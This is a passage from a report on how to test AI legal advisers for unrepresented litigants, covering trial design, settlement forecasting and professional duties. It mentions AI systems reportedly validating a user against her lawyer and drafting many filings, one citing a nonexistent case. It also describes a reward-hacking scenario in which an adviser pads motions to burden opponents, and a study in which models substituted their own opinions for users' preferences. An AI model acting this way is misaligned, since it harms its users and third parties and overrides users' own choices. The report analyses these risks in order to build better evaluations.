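Suppose a court let researchers do the same with people sued by debt collectors. One group would get the court's usual guide and a list of legal aid offices. A second would also get an AI adviser. A third would get the same adviser, instructed to ask for missing facts and compare the alternatives before recommending any step. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the adviser helps, and comparing the second and third would show whether more attention to strategy makes a difference.

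Bernal and Caspi's main outcomes include whether the tenant files an answer, which makes sense for a trial of notices that tell people to respond. In a trial of advice, counting answers would reward the adviser for producing documents. A better main outcome would be what the debt had cost each person a year later, including payments, court costs and whatever she still owed. The researchers would have to ask participants about private settlements and payments like Maria's $50, because court records wouldn't show them. They should also record the hours people spent on the case and any money taken from their wages. The Los Angeles team hopes to follow tenants' credit records and to use mobile phone data to see whether they move home.

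The trial would also have to be large, because harm to a few people barely changes an average. If one defendant in twenty has a debt as old as Maria's, and the adviser makes each of those people 20 percentage points more likely to lose, the overall rate of losing rises by one point. Bernal and Caspi calculate that they could detect a difference of 3.1 points with about 4,000 cases in each group. By the same calculation, detecting a one-point difference would take nearly 40,000 cases in each group.

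If the researchers enrolled only people with very old debts, they would need about 100 in each group. But they would know that every participant probably had a complete defence, and they could hardly justify staying silent while some of them gave it up. They could instead enroll everyone and check the age of the debts after the cases ended, which would take about 2,000 people in each group. Or they could warn everyone about the time limit at the start, which is the kindest choice but would prevent the mistake that the trial is meant to measure.

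Greiner and Pattanayak had an easier ethical problem because the bureau could not help everyone, so a random draw was a fair way to allocate its time. Only two or three eligible callers refused to take part. An AI adviser's time is not scarce in this way, and members of the control group could use ChatGPT on their own. The trial would then compare the court's adviser with whatever people already use. That would help a court decide whether to offer an adviser, but it can't show what AI advice does for someone who would otherwise have none.

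Participants would also need protection from irreversible mistakes. A lawyer could review any advice to pay, settle or give up a defence before the client saw it. Luettgau and colleagues used an automatic filter to replace potentially harmful messages, and later estimated that 22 of their 2,302 participants would otherwise have seen at least one. The reviewing lawyers could likewise count the steps they blocked, and that count would itself be valuable evidence. But the results would describe an adviser supervised by a lawyer, and most people who ask a chatbot about a lawsuit have no lawyer checking its advice. The researchers would also need to limit what they stored, since a collector might demand the conversations.

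Results from even a well-run trial would arrive late. Luettgau and colleagues published results in November 2025 for a model version from May 2024. A debt case and its consequences can easily take a year to play out, and by then the company behind the adviser would probably have replaced the model. With the participants' permission, researchers could keep the case files and test what newer models would have advised. But whenever a newer model recommended a different step, nobody would know how the case would have turned out if the litigant had taken it.

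## How to judge a decision when the result is uncertain

Even when a litigant follows the advice and her case ends, the result is weak evidence about the advice. Suppose the hotel offers the caterer $45,000 and her adviser tells her to refuse. On the earlier figures this is bad advice, because a trial is worth only $30,000 to her at that point. But it will look brilliant if she wins at trial and nets $80,000, and reckless if she loses and is $20,000 out of pocket.

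The four views differ on what to use instead of the verdict. Supporters of rubrics trust experienced lawyers to know which choice was right. Supporters of simulated opponents prefer to estimate the average result of each choice. People who want to measure real outcomes accept that one verdict means little, but they trust the average of thousands. Tests with simulated clients have mostly used the court's findings as their answer key, which is the closest of the four approaches to judging by a single verdict.

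### Rejected offers and later verdicts

*Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) graded settlement decisions by their results. It covered 2,054 California cases from 2002 to 2005 in which both sides had lawyers, failed to settle, and went to trial or arbitration. A party made an "error" if the outcome left it no better off than the other side's last offer would have.

| | Plaintiffs | Defendants |
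|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with an error | 61.2% | 24.3% |
| Average cost of an error | $43,100 | $1.14 million |

In the other 14.5% of cases, the award fell between the two sides' positions and neither had erred.

This measure, on which plaintiffs' lawyers do very badly, relies on hindsight. Suppose 100 caterers with the same even odds each refuse $20,000. They are right to refuse, because a trial is worth $30,000 on average, yet about 50 of them will lose and be counted as errors. If they each refuse $45,000 instead, they each make a $15,000 mistake, but about 50 are still counted as errors, so the error rate doesn't distinguish the good decision from the bad one.

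All-or-nothing verdicts also raise the combined error rate. If the caterer demands $60,000, the hotel offers $40,000 and the jury awards either $100,000 or nothing, one side always errs, even if both know the odds exactly.

Averages are more informative because luck tends to cancel out over many cases. Weighted by the size of each group in the study, the average final offer that plaintiffs refused was about $112,000, and their average award was about $536,000. Defendants had refused an average demand of about $667,000, so they paid about $131,000 less than the plaintiffs had asked for. Before legal bills, both sides did better on average by refusing. Medical malpractice plaintiffs had the highest error rate, at 80.8%, but the average award in their cases was $234,800, compared with an average offer of $31,280.

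A few enormous verdicts drive these averages, and a risk-averse plaintiff might sensibly have preferred the smaller, certain sum. The wide gap between offers and demands also suggests another mistake, which is failing to propose a settlement near the average award. Such a settlement would have left both sides with about the same money, on average, without a trial. The study's definition can't count this mistake because it covers only refusals of deals that were proposed.

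The study is still useful for comparing groups of cases. Plaintiffs erred in 64% of jury trials but only 29% of arbitrations, and the type of case also mattered a lot. The final statistical model did not include the lawyers' experience or the size of their firms. When a plaintiff's lawyer also worked as a mediator, the plaintiff's error rate was 48.5%. That could reflect better judgment, but those cases covered a longer period, and the lawyers were not randomly assigned.

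Jeff Trueman, a mediator, objects that some of the lawyers who "erred" would try the same cases again because they define success differently. This probably explains only a small share of the errors. Kiser and colleagues cite earlier interviews with 735 lawyers, only three of whom mentioned a desire for vindication as a reason for going to trial.

### How well lawyers forecast their own cases

It is fairer to ask for a forecast before anyone knows the result. For *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked each of 481 American lawyers about a real case the lawyer expected to go to trial within a year. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and estimated the probability of getting that or better.

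A lawyer who gives herself a 70% chance of success and then fails hasn't necessarily judged badly. But lawyers who say 70% should succeed about 70% of the time, and if they do, they are *calibrated*.

These lawyers were overconfident on average, giving themselves a 64% chance of success but succeeding 57% of the time. The most confident lawyers overestimated their chances the most, while those who put their chances at 45% or less were too pessimistic, with an average forecast of 27% and a success rate of 48%. Lawyers for civil plaintiffs and civil defendants both forecast 65% on average, but the plaintiffs' lawyers succeeded 52% of the time and the defence lawyers 63%. If the caterer's lawyer overestimated her chances by as much as the average plaintiff's lawyer did, he would set her minimum at $43,500 instead of $30,000, and she would refuse offers that she should accept.

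Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were no better calibrated than the rest. Asking lawyers to list reasons they might fail didn't improve their calibration either. After their cases ended, 66% said they had met their goal, although only 57% had, so lawyers' memories of their own cases are a poor source for an answer key.

The study is limited because the lawyers chose which case to discuss, and Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues had to drop 39% of the original cases when trial dates slipped. But the pattern is a problem for expert rubrics whenever the right answer depends on the odds. Asking ten lawyers instead of one reduces random disagreement, but it doesn't remove optimism that all ten share. A panel with no stake in the case may be more realistic, but the study did not test this.

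Lawyers may still judge better than their clients. In the experiments in *Psychology, Economics, and Settlement* (Korobkin and Guthrie, 1997), lawyers seemed to come closer than non-lawyers to weighing settlement against trial the way economists' models assume.

### Forecasts from the court record

An evaluator needs probabilities to calculate expected value, and court records are an obvious source. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how good forecasts based on these records can be. The study used a random sample of 102,721 civil lawsuits that began between 1996 and 2022 in state and federal courts across 12 states. The case files held 835,190 filings and court orders.

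A language model answered a fixed set of questions about each document, such as who was suing and whether a motion was pending, and wrote a short summary. A second program used this information to estimate the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle at each filing. It also looked up how often plaintiffs had won the most similar earlier cases. Lera and colleagues trained this program on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%. Its input excluded the document that ended the case and anything filed later, which avoided the kind of hindsight built into Kiser's measure.

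The outcome the program rated most likely was correct for 61% of filings, while always guessing "settlement" would have been correct for 45%. For about one filing in twenty, the program gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, and 97% of those win forecasts and 95% of those loss forecasts were correct. The results of similar cases were the most predictive, and once the program had them, information about the judge and the law firms added little.

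Lera and colleagues measure the uncertainty of each forecast by its *entropy*. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the three outcomes, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

The entropy of a forecast is zero when one outcome is certain and about 1.10 when all three are equally likely. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 0.80, and the average filing was roughly that uncertain.

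Injury and other tort cases were the most predictable, and state cases were more predictable than federal ones. Disputes over business, property, and patents or other intellectual property were the hardest to predict, as were cases with a company on either side. The caterer's suit against a hotel is a contract case, and contract cases fell in the middle.

Adding information about the facts, similar cases, judges and law firms to a simpler version of the program improved accuracy by up to nine percentage points in easier cases, but not at all in the hardest ones, where people most need the help. Forecasts also didn't become more certain as more documents were filed, once the researchers accounted for hard cases lasting longer. The parties may well have learned things that never reached the public file, such as what a witness admitted at a deposition. Still, an evaluator shouldn't automatically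 reward an adviser for telling a client to wait. The adviser should be able to name the event that might change the decision.

### What this means for scoring settlement advice

Settlement was most common at low to intermediate uncertainty, where more than half of the filings came from cases that settled. The share was about a quarter among the most predictable filings and about a third among the least predictable. One explanation is that the losing side in a clear case often doesn't fight, so the case ends in a default or a dismissal, while in very uncertain cases the two sides disagree too much to make a deal.

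Part of this pattern comes from the measure itself. A forecast with maximum entropy gives a win, a loss and a settlement a one-in-three chance each, while a nearly certain forecast usually predicts a win or a loss. The finding also describes what litigants did, which may not be what they should have done. So an evaluator can't mark an adviser wrong for recommending a trial in the kind of case that usually settles.

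A test built from court judgments will contain too few cases of intermediate uncertainty, because so many of them settle. These may be the cases in which advice about a settlement offer matters most.

Forecasts like these also need adjusting before a litigant can use them to value a settlement offer. Suppose the program gives the caterer a 35% chance of winning, 25% of losing and 40% of settling. If settlements are left out, her chance of winning is 35 in 60, or 58%. That figure may be wrong, because cases that settle may differ from cases that don't. Many private settlements also appear in the records only as dismissals, which Lera and colleagues had to count as losses. Settlements make up 34% of cases in their data, but they cite an estimate of about two-thirds for two federal districts. Even a confident forecast of a "loss" may therefore mean that the plaintiff will accept a payment and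 drop the suit.

A careful evaluator might only be able to estimate the caterer's chance of winning at trial as between 45% and 70%, which makes a trial worth between $25,000 and $50,000 to her. Anywhere in that range, an adviser would be wrong to tell her to accept $20,000 when she could go to trial instead, or to refuse $55,000. The hotel's $45,000 offer is within the range of what a trial might be worth, so the evaluator should accept advice either to take it or to refuse it, as long as the adviser doesn't pretend to be sure.

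The evaluator can also grade the adviser's probabilities. If an AI model estimates a 70% chance of success in each of several hundred cases, she can test its calibration by checking whether about 70% of them succeed. A good adviser also has to distinguish strong cases from weak ones, because one that gives every plaintiff the average success rate will be perfectly calibrated but nearly useless.

### How often lawyers agree about strategy

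Lawyers agree fairly well on whether an answer gets the law right, as the attorneys who marked answers for Legal Research Bench did. There is less evidence about strategy, and it suggests that they agree less. *How Lawyers' Intuitions Prolong Litigation* (Wistrich and Rachlinski, 2013) cites three older works in which experienced lawyers put widely different values on the same case.

Canadian Lawyer magazine describes an experiment in which Wistrich and Rachlinski gave lawyers an injury case with a client who was anxious to settle. Of the lawyers who got a simple version of the file, 66% would have advised her to accept the offer, compared with 44% of those who got a complex version. Two lawyers picked at random from the first group would agree 55% of the time, and two from the second group 51%. With only two possible answers, agreement in a large group can't fall below 50%.

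The comparison with Legal Research Bench is rough, because marking an answer is easier than advising a client, and one experiment can't represent all strategic choices. But a rubric writer from the first group might well have required that an answer "advises the client to accept", and a third of her colleagues would have failed that criterion.

Malpractice law doesn't provide a set of correct answers for grading strategic decisions either. Courts give lawyers' strategic judgments the highest deference, according to *Settlement Malpractice*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, and fewer than 1% of reported malpractice cases relate to settlement.

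### Where each standard works

Expert judgment is good enough when a rule determines the right decision. If the Oregon manufacturer has a jurisdiction defence and leaves it out of its first motion, any lawyer who knows Rule 12 can see the mistake without estimating a probability. The omission is a mistake whether or not the company wins. The expert only has to know the relevant facts, such as where the company does business or, in Maria's case, which state she lives in and when she last paid.

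The caterer's motion is different because the answer depends on its chance of success. The evaluator needs to calculate the expected value repeatedly, across the plausible range of inputs. Litigators already use decision trees for this, multiplying the chances at each stage of a case. According to an article in Dispute Resolution Magazine (2015), the numbers can help clients feel comfortable with a decision if lawyers use them with care. That comfort can be misplaced, since a tree built on an overconfident lawyer's guesses looks as rigorous as one built on good data.

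When competent lawyers disagree, the evaluator should find out why before she scores anyone. She can ask each lawyer for a probability as well as a recommendation. If one thinks the caterer has a 40% chance of winning and another thinks 60%, the results of enough similar cases will show who was closer. If they agree on the odds but one would gamble and the other wouldn't, more data won't settle the disagreement, because it is about how much risk the client should take.

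Observed results are the best check on the other two standards, but only across many cases. They can reveal that a panel is too optimistic or that a calculation leaves out something important, but not whether an adviser gave a particular client good advice.

### Data that could settle the dispute

Since 1957, most lawyers in New York City who work for a share of the winnings have had to file a statement when a case ends, giving the amount of any settlement or judgment, the lawyer's fee and the expenses. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Klerman, 2017) uses these statements and reports that 84% of cases in the state courts settled, and that settled and litigated cases had almost the same average recovery. This doesn't prove that settling was as good as litigating, because the two groups of cases may have been very different to begin with.

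To compare the three standards, researchers would also need every offer, its date, and the case file as it stood that day. They could have a panel of lawyers and a forecasting program each evaluate the offer using only that file, before anyone looked up the outcome. They would then check whether the refusals that each rated as mistakes left clients worse off on average, after costs.

Refused offers are the best place to start, because researchers would know exactly what the client gave up. But if each client has an even chance of winning $100,000 or nothing at trial, researchers would need about 240 refusals to reliably detect an average loss of $9,000. Accepted offers are much harder to judge because nobody finds out what the client would have won at trial, so an adviser who tells clients to settle for too little could go unnoticed for years.

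## Whose interests count, and who decides

In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled her disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life. A year later she tried to undo the settlement, allegedly with ChatGPT's help, and dozens of court filings followed.

The insurer is now suing OpenAI over those filings. *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (Bayles, 2026) reports that Dela Torre has defended ChatGPT in court papers as "a tool specifically designed to help individuals like me". An evaluator grading the advice she got would first have to decide whether to judge it by what she wanted, by what was good for her in the long run, or by the burden it put on everyone else.

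### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Nippon Life (2026) alleges in its complaint that one of Dela Torre's lawyers told her she could not reopen the case, that ChatGPT agreed he was gaslighting her, and that she then fired her lawyers. She then allegedly used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, in which she argued that her lawyer had pressured her to sign a blank signature page and that she had not known some of the terms. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, writing that her "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". The day before the denial, she had sued two other companies, and in March she added Nippon Life to that case.

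Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, gives a total of over 60 filings. The complaint lists nearly 90 across the two cases, including at least one that cited a nonexistent decision. Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT drafted or helped draft all of them.

The insurer accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her abuse the court process, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order stopping OpenAI from giving her any more legal help.

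In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, it argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judges in her cases should decide whether her arguments were appropriate. It also argued that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that the insurer's claims require.

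The insurer replied that OpenAI is responsible for its tool and showed its own intent in how it trained the model. It later pointed out that OpenAI had described the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 as "hyperfocused" on their goal. That description is awkward for OpenAI because it says its models have no intentions. Kalish thinks OpenAI is contradicting itself by praising ChatGPT's legal help while denying that it gives any. But the insurer also made an odd choice by relying on an older law about unlicensed individuals rather than Illinois's 1917 law against corporations practising law, which fits OpenAI fairly well.

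As of October 2026, the court had not yet ruled on OpenAI's motion to dismiss the case. No court had found that ChatGPT gave Dela Torre bad advice, or that OpenAI would be liable if it had.

Because the insurer is the one suing, the complaint describes harm to the insurer in much more detail than harm to her. The motion to reopen was probably a mistake for her too, since it had little chance of success and she lost her lawyers along the way. But drafting it with ChatGPT cost her almost nothing. Someone who badly wants a judge to hear her story might sensibly file a motion with a 2% chance of success if the other side will bear most of the expense. Such a motion may not be self-defeating, because the harm falls on the opponent.

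### Serving the client's stated goal

The American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, which most states have adopted with some changes, start from the client's wishes. Under Rule 1.2, a lawyer must follow the client's decisions about the objectives of the case, including whether to settle, and must consult the client about how to pursue them (American Bar Association, *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, 2021). Rule 1.4 adds that the lawyer must explain things well enough for the client to make informed decisions. These rules don't bind chatbots, but they are an obvious model for an AI adviser.

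A client may have good reasons to want something other than money. The caterer, for example, might prefer a public ruling to a settlement. In that case, an adviser that pushes her to settle is substituting its own goal for hers. On this view, the evaluator should take the client's values as given and use them to calculate regret.

Decisions can be hard to divide between client and lawyer. An earlier official comment on the rule, quoted in vLex's *§4.3 RPC 1.2*, said that a clear line between objectives and means sometimes cannot be drawn. It left technical and tactical questions to the lawyer, but told the lawyer to defer to the client on expense and on concern for other people whom a step might hurt. A lawyer could reasonably advise against the caterer's motion for summary judgment on tactical grounds, but the motion would also cost $5,000 and expose her partner's private doubts, and she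 may care about both.

An adviser can serve a client's goal without agreeing with her theory about how to reach it, so this position need not lead to legal sycophancy, which is the usual worry about it. Maria wanted to deal with a debt she couldn't easily pay, and she thought she should show good faith by sending $50. An adviser who served her goal would have questioned that theory. Dela Torre wanted more from her disability claim, or at least to know that her lawyer had treated her fairly. An honest estimate of her chances would have served both goals, and neither required an adviser to agree with her about the lawyer.

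The main difficulty comes when a client understands the odds and still makes a choice she later considers bad. People in a dispute are often angry or short of money. A plaintiff who refuses a fair offer because she is furious may deeply regret it months later, even though her adviser followed her instructions perfectly.

### Serving the client's longer-term interests

Rule 2.1 requires a lawyer to use independent judgment and give candid advice, which a client may not want to hear. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, told Bayles that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people "No, you can't do that". She thinks AI is bad at this because it treats everything as possible.

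*Position* (Anderson, Kumar et al., 2026) makes the general case for AI that gives this kind of advice. Developers mostly train chatbots on which of two replies people prefer. This works well when users can tell at once whether an answer is good, but badly for hard decisions, because the results arrive weeks or months later and nobody feeds them back into training. The paper calls for every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode optimised for users' long-term well-being. Users could also choose the adviser's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The adviser would have to explain any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

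Their proposal concerns personal and emotional advice, but most of it also applies to lawsuits. A legal adviser in the coach role might tell Dela Torre that she could file the motion, that it would very probably fail, and that her lawyer's reply was correct. If she still wanted the motion, the adviser would draft it. But the right to overrule the adviser protects a user less in law than in most personal matters, because she may not learn she was wrong until a deadline has passed.

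Anderson and colleagues would measure regret in its everyday sense, among other outcomes. On its own, this is a poor measure for litigation because regret depends partly on luck.

An adviser that acts on its own view of the client's interests also needs a way to know what those interests are. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested what AI models do when they have to work this out. In political theory, a *delegate* votes as the people she represents would vote, while a *trustee* votes for what she thinks is best for them.

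The researchers used GPT-4o to invent biographies of 100 Americans, and then had four models vote on their behalf. As delegates, the models simply predicted each person's vote. As trustees, they estimated how good each result would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. A formula combined the scores:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ the score for the last. When α is close to 1, the distant future counts nearly as much as the present. The trustee votes yes if U is higher for yes than for no. In a simpler version, the models gave one short-term score and one long-term score, and the researchers varied the weight on each.

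Some votes concerned five topics on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, and others concerned contested policies. Before the experiment, each model gave its opinion on every policy. The table shows how often votes on the contested policies matched the model's own opinion.

| Model | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
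| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

When the models had to decide what was good for people (the trustee approach), they tended to choose what they already favoured. Support for more immigration rose from 59% under the delegate approach to 92% under the trustee approach. The change was largest for people whose views differed most from the models'. Votes on behalf of Republicans matched the model's opinion 19% of the time under the delegate approach and about 62% under the trustee approach. For Democrats, the figure fell slightly, from 92% to 86%, and for people earning under $50,000 it rose from 54% to 76%.

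On the topics with expert agreement, trustee votes generally moved towards the experts. For Republicans, agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. But the experiment can't show that thinking about people's long-term interests made the votes wiser, because each model's own opinion already matched the experts' on all five topics. A model that merely voted for its own opinion more often would have produced the same improvement.

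The voters were also fictional, so nobody could ask them whether they would have approved of the trustee's choice in hindsight. Choosing a policy for a country is also different from choosing a settlement. Still, the result is a reason for caution in legal advice, because many people who go to court without a lawyer have low incomes, and the model's opinion displaced predicted preferences more for low earners than for high earners. If a model rates settling as better for most people, it may rate it as better for the caterer too, even after she has explained why she wants a trial.

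The damage depends on the kind of question the adviser is answering. Maria gains from an adviser that overrides her wish to send $50, because nearly anyone in her position would want to keep a complete defence. People agree much less about how much risk the caterer should take or how much a public ruling is worth. On those questions, an adviser acting as a trustee has little basis for its decision except its own preferences.

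### Keeping AI to information

Some courts discourage litigants from asking AI for strategy. The Arizona Court of Appeals' *Things to Know About Using Artificial Intelligence ("AI")* tells people without lawyers to "Use AI for Understanding, Not Strategy". It says they can use AI to learn legal terms, organise papers and write rough drafts, but not to make legal arguments or plan their case. The California Courts' *Using AI for Your Court Case?* is more permissive. It says AI may help draft letters, forms and court papers, but warns that AI's advice may not fit the case.

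The argument for this limit is much older than AI. In an 1841 case that Kalish describes, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a filing signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, saying the licensing rule protected against the "unskillfulness of pretenders". A person who can't judge legal advice can't easily tell a good adviser from a bad one. If AI advisers sound equally confident whether their advice is good or bad, and nobody has shown that they choose good steps, it is reasonable to keep people from relying on them for the most dangerous decisions.

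Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) goes further and proposes building the limit into the software. A legal AI system would have to refuse to give any legal conclusion about a particular user's situation, even if the user instructed it otherwise. Outside experts would check the system before release. According to Nippon Life, OpenAI's terms of use have prohibited tailored legal advice since October 2025, but *Designed to Cross* dismisses such a ban as a disclaimer that shifts the blame to the user.

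A rule like this might not have stopped the harm in either of this report's main examples. Arizona's guidance allows rough drafts, so Maria could still have gotten her letter. Asking whether she should send it would have gone beyond what the guidance allows, even though that question could have helped her avoid the harm. In Dela Torre's case, the answer that allegedly led her to fire her lawyers was about his tone and her feelings, so a filter for legal conclusions might have let it through.

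The limit works better if the adviser volunteers relevant information. The adviser could tell everyone who asks about an old debt that a part payment may restart the period for suing, without commenting on the user's case. That would probably have been enough for Maria. General information like this would not help the caterer, who needs someone to weigh a 10% chance against the contents of a particular email chain.

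People who work on access to justice object that most litigants are not choosing between AI and a lawyer. The Constitution guarantees a lawyer to people facing serious criminal charges but not to people in ordinary civil cases. The Legal Services Corporation reported in 2022 that people asked for its help 1.9 million times a year, and that half of those requests went unmet for lack of resources. David Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told Bayles that many people without lawyers face banks, landlords or the government. He argues that if their alternative is an imperfect tool that lets them navigate the case, policymakers should take that into account. He also notes that licensing can protect lawyers' incomes as well as their clients.

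Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts answers that "access to bad legal help isn't really access to justice". She is right that bad help can be worse than none, as Maria's letter shows. But whether a given adviser's help is that bad in a given kind of case is a factual question, and a ban on strategic advice would prevent anyone from answering it. The ban would also affect the two sides unequally, because the collector's lawyers could use AI to plan their strategy and then check its work, while Maria could use it only to look up words.

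Tripp told Bayles that a group of experts tried to write a fact sheet on AI for people without lawyers, but found it was either too general or too specific to be really useful. The group instead wrote talking points for the professionals who help those people.

### Duties to the court and the other side

All three positions concern what is good for the client, but a lawyer also owes duties to other people. The official comment in Massachusetts' *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2* gives the client ultimate authority over the purposes of the case, within the limits of the law and the lawyer's professional obligations. Part (d) of the rule forbids a lawyer from helping with conduct that she knows is criminal or fraudulent. The version from the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes expressly allows her to discuss the legal consequences of any plan, so an AI adviser could explain why a plan is fraudulent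 without helping to carry it out.

Lawyers must also be honest with the court, even when it hurts the client. Under Model Rule 3.3, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement to a judge. If the other side has missed a directly opposing decision from a higher court in the same jurisdiction, the lawyer must point it out, whereas an adviser that aimed only for the best result for its client would not mention it.

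Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also applies to litigants without lawyers. Anyone who signs a court paper certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims have or are likely to have evidence behind them, that its legal arguments are not frivolous, and that its purpose is not to harass, delay or run up costs. A judge can punish a breach, and because ChatGPT does not sign the paper, the penalty falls on the user. Dela Torre asked the court to punish one of the insurer's lawyers under Rule 11, but according to Nippon Life she did not give the 21 days' notice that the rule requires.

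Courts can declare a litigant who keeps filing hopeless papers *vexatious* and require her to get permission before she starts another case. In California, a person can qualify by losing five cases in seven years without a lawyer. Such an order protects other people, but it also makes it harder for the litigant to bring a good claim later. An adviser that encourages weak filings can therefore harm its own client in a way that isn't visible in any single filing.

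AI makes it much easier to burden others. In 2026 a UK tribunal had to deal with a 132,000-word written argument that AI had drafted. At 250 words a minute, one person would need almost nine hours to read it once. A tribunal can't safely skip parts of such a document, because any part may contain a good point. The other side has to read it too.

An evaluator shouldn't simply accept the opposing party's account of what counts as abuse. Nippon Life describes Dela Torre's filings as a campaign of revenge, and cites her repeated references to her disability as part of a "narrative of personal grievance". But a disabled woman who believed an insurer had wrongly cut off her benefits might mention her disability because it was relevant to her claim.

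### When a high score rewards abuse

The caterer's motion shows how a test could go wrong. If drafting the motion costs $5,000, it has nuisance value only if the hotel's response would cost more than $18,000. If an AI adviser drafts it for free, that threshold falls to $8,000.

Now suppose the adviser attaches hundreds of unnecessary pages, so that responding would cost the hotel $30,000. The hotel settles for $61,000, which is the $46,000 it would expect to pay after a ruling plus half of the $30,000 it saves by not responding. The caterer is $11,000 better off than if she had never filed, though no judge has read the motion. The adviser gets top marks on a test that scores only the caterer's money, and if a developer uses that test for training, the model learns to pad its motions. This risk is plausible because LegalSim's trained player earned points for burdening its opponent, and the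 bargaining models became less honest when they were rewarded only for money.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for costs that the adviser imposes on others. The hotel spent nothing on its response, so the evaluator has to estimate what the motion would have cost it. A penalty of 25 cents per dollar of that estimate comes to $7,500, which leaves the padded motion $3,500 ahead. At 50 cents per dollar, the penalty is $15,000 and the padded motion ends up $4,000 behind.

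But the same penalty would punish ordinary litigation. If the caterer asks for documents that cost the hotel $30,000 to find and that improve her expected result by $12,000, a 50-cent penalty would make a lawful and useful request count as a mistake. Setting the rate also means judging how much the hotel's money matters compared with hers, and the evaluator has no obvious way to do that.

A penalty is a particularly bad way to handle lying, because an adviser that can win $100,000 with a false statement will pay a $20,000 penalty every time.

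The other remedy is to set a hard limit and fail any adviser that breaks it, however much the client gains. A hard limit suits conduct that the rules forbid and a grader can identify, such as false statements, invented evidence and breaches of court orders. Anderson and colleagues likewise treat harm to other people as a constraint on their well-being mode.

Hard limits work less well against the padded motion. It has a 10% chance of success, so it isn't frivolous, and each attachment may be genuine. It is abusive because of its purpose, which the adviser may never state. The same problem arises with LegalSim's streams of small demands. A limit that is too strict will also fail advisers who help people with honest but weak claims. Rule 11 deliberately allows reasonable arguments for changing the law.

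An evaluator should probably set hard limits on dishonesty and disobedience, and report the estimated burden on other people separately from the client's gain. Readers could then see, for example, that an adviser won its clients an extra $2,000 by imposing $30,000 in costs on other people, and judge that for themselves. A developer who wants to train on the results will still have to combine the two figures, but the choice of how to weigh them will be visible.

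### What each position would have a test record

Companies that sell AI legal help already have a legal reason to test it. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000, and the final order in 2025 forbids it to say its service performs that well unless it has evidence. The evidence a company needs therefore depends on what it promises. A high score for legal accuracy would support a promise to explain court procedure, but not a promise to help people win.

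Suppose the caterer tells an AI adviser that the hotel has offered $50,000 and that she would rather have a public ruling.

If the client's goal comes first, the test should record whether the adviser asked the client how much the ruling matters to her, told her a trial would cost her about $20,000 on average, and then helped with whichever option she chose. An adviser that kept arguing after she understood the cost would lose marks.

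If her longer-term interests come first, the test should also record whether the adviser challenged her, what reasons it gave, and how she was doing a year later in money, time and peace of mind. The test should include several clients with the same case but different attitudes to risk. If the adviser tells them all to settle, it is probably following its own opinion, as the trustee models did.

If AI should only inform litigants, the test should record whether the AI explained settlement and trial accurately, mentioned the risks without being asked, declined to recommend either option, and told the litigant where to find a lawyer. It should then record whether the litigant found one. If half the people in the test are turned away by legal aid and guess whether to settle, the AI's score should also include their results.

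## How to build a test that catches self-defeating advice

Nobody appears to have published a test for self-defeating legal advice. Most of the parts exist, mainly in tests of coding and customer-service agents. These parts are pairs of tasks that differ in one fact, simulated users, and programs that go back to a decision and try the alternatives. The design below combines them in six steps. The caterer's pair of cases, the price on seeing a lawyer and the three separate legal scores are new proposals that nobody has tried on a model.

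### 1. Choose a trap with a settled answer

For some traps, such as the Oregon manufacturer's missing jurisdiction defence, a legal rule determines the right answer. Other traps require a calculation, so the designer has to give the adviser the figures, such as how often a judge grants a certain motion. The calculated answer is then correct within the test, even if real judges are less predictable.

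The adviser must also be able to find the deciding fact before it gives its advice. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 502 points at which an AI agent doing software or research work could have gone two ways, and used the recorded results to label one way as better. Fourteen models then chose between the two without seeing what happened next. A model had to choose correctly with the options in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

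The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. On average, the models scored 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible, but only 21.0% when the evidence emerged after more work. Letting two of the models reason for longer made almost no difference. Since 21% is no better than guessing, some of those questions may have been impossible to answer at the time. Human reviewers agreed with the labels in 170 of 172 clear judgments, but they had read how things turned out before judging.

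In a legal test, questions like these would penalize advisers for bad luck. A question can fairly depend on the date of Maria's last payment, because she can look it up and the adviser can ask her for it.

### 2. Write each case twice

*Paired scenarios* are two test cases that differ in one fact, which makes the same step right in one and wrong in the other. The fact could be when Maria last paid, or which judge hears the caterer's early motion.

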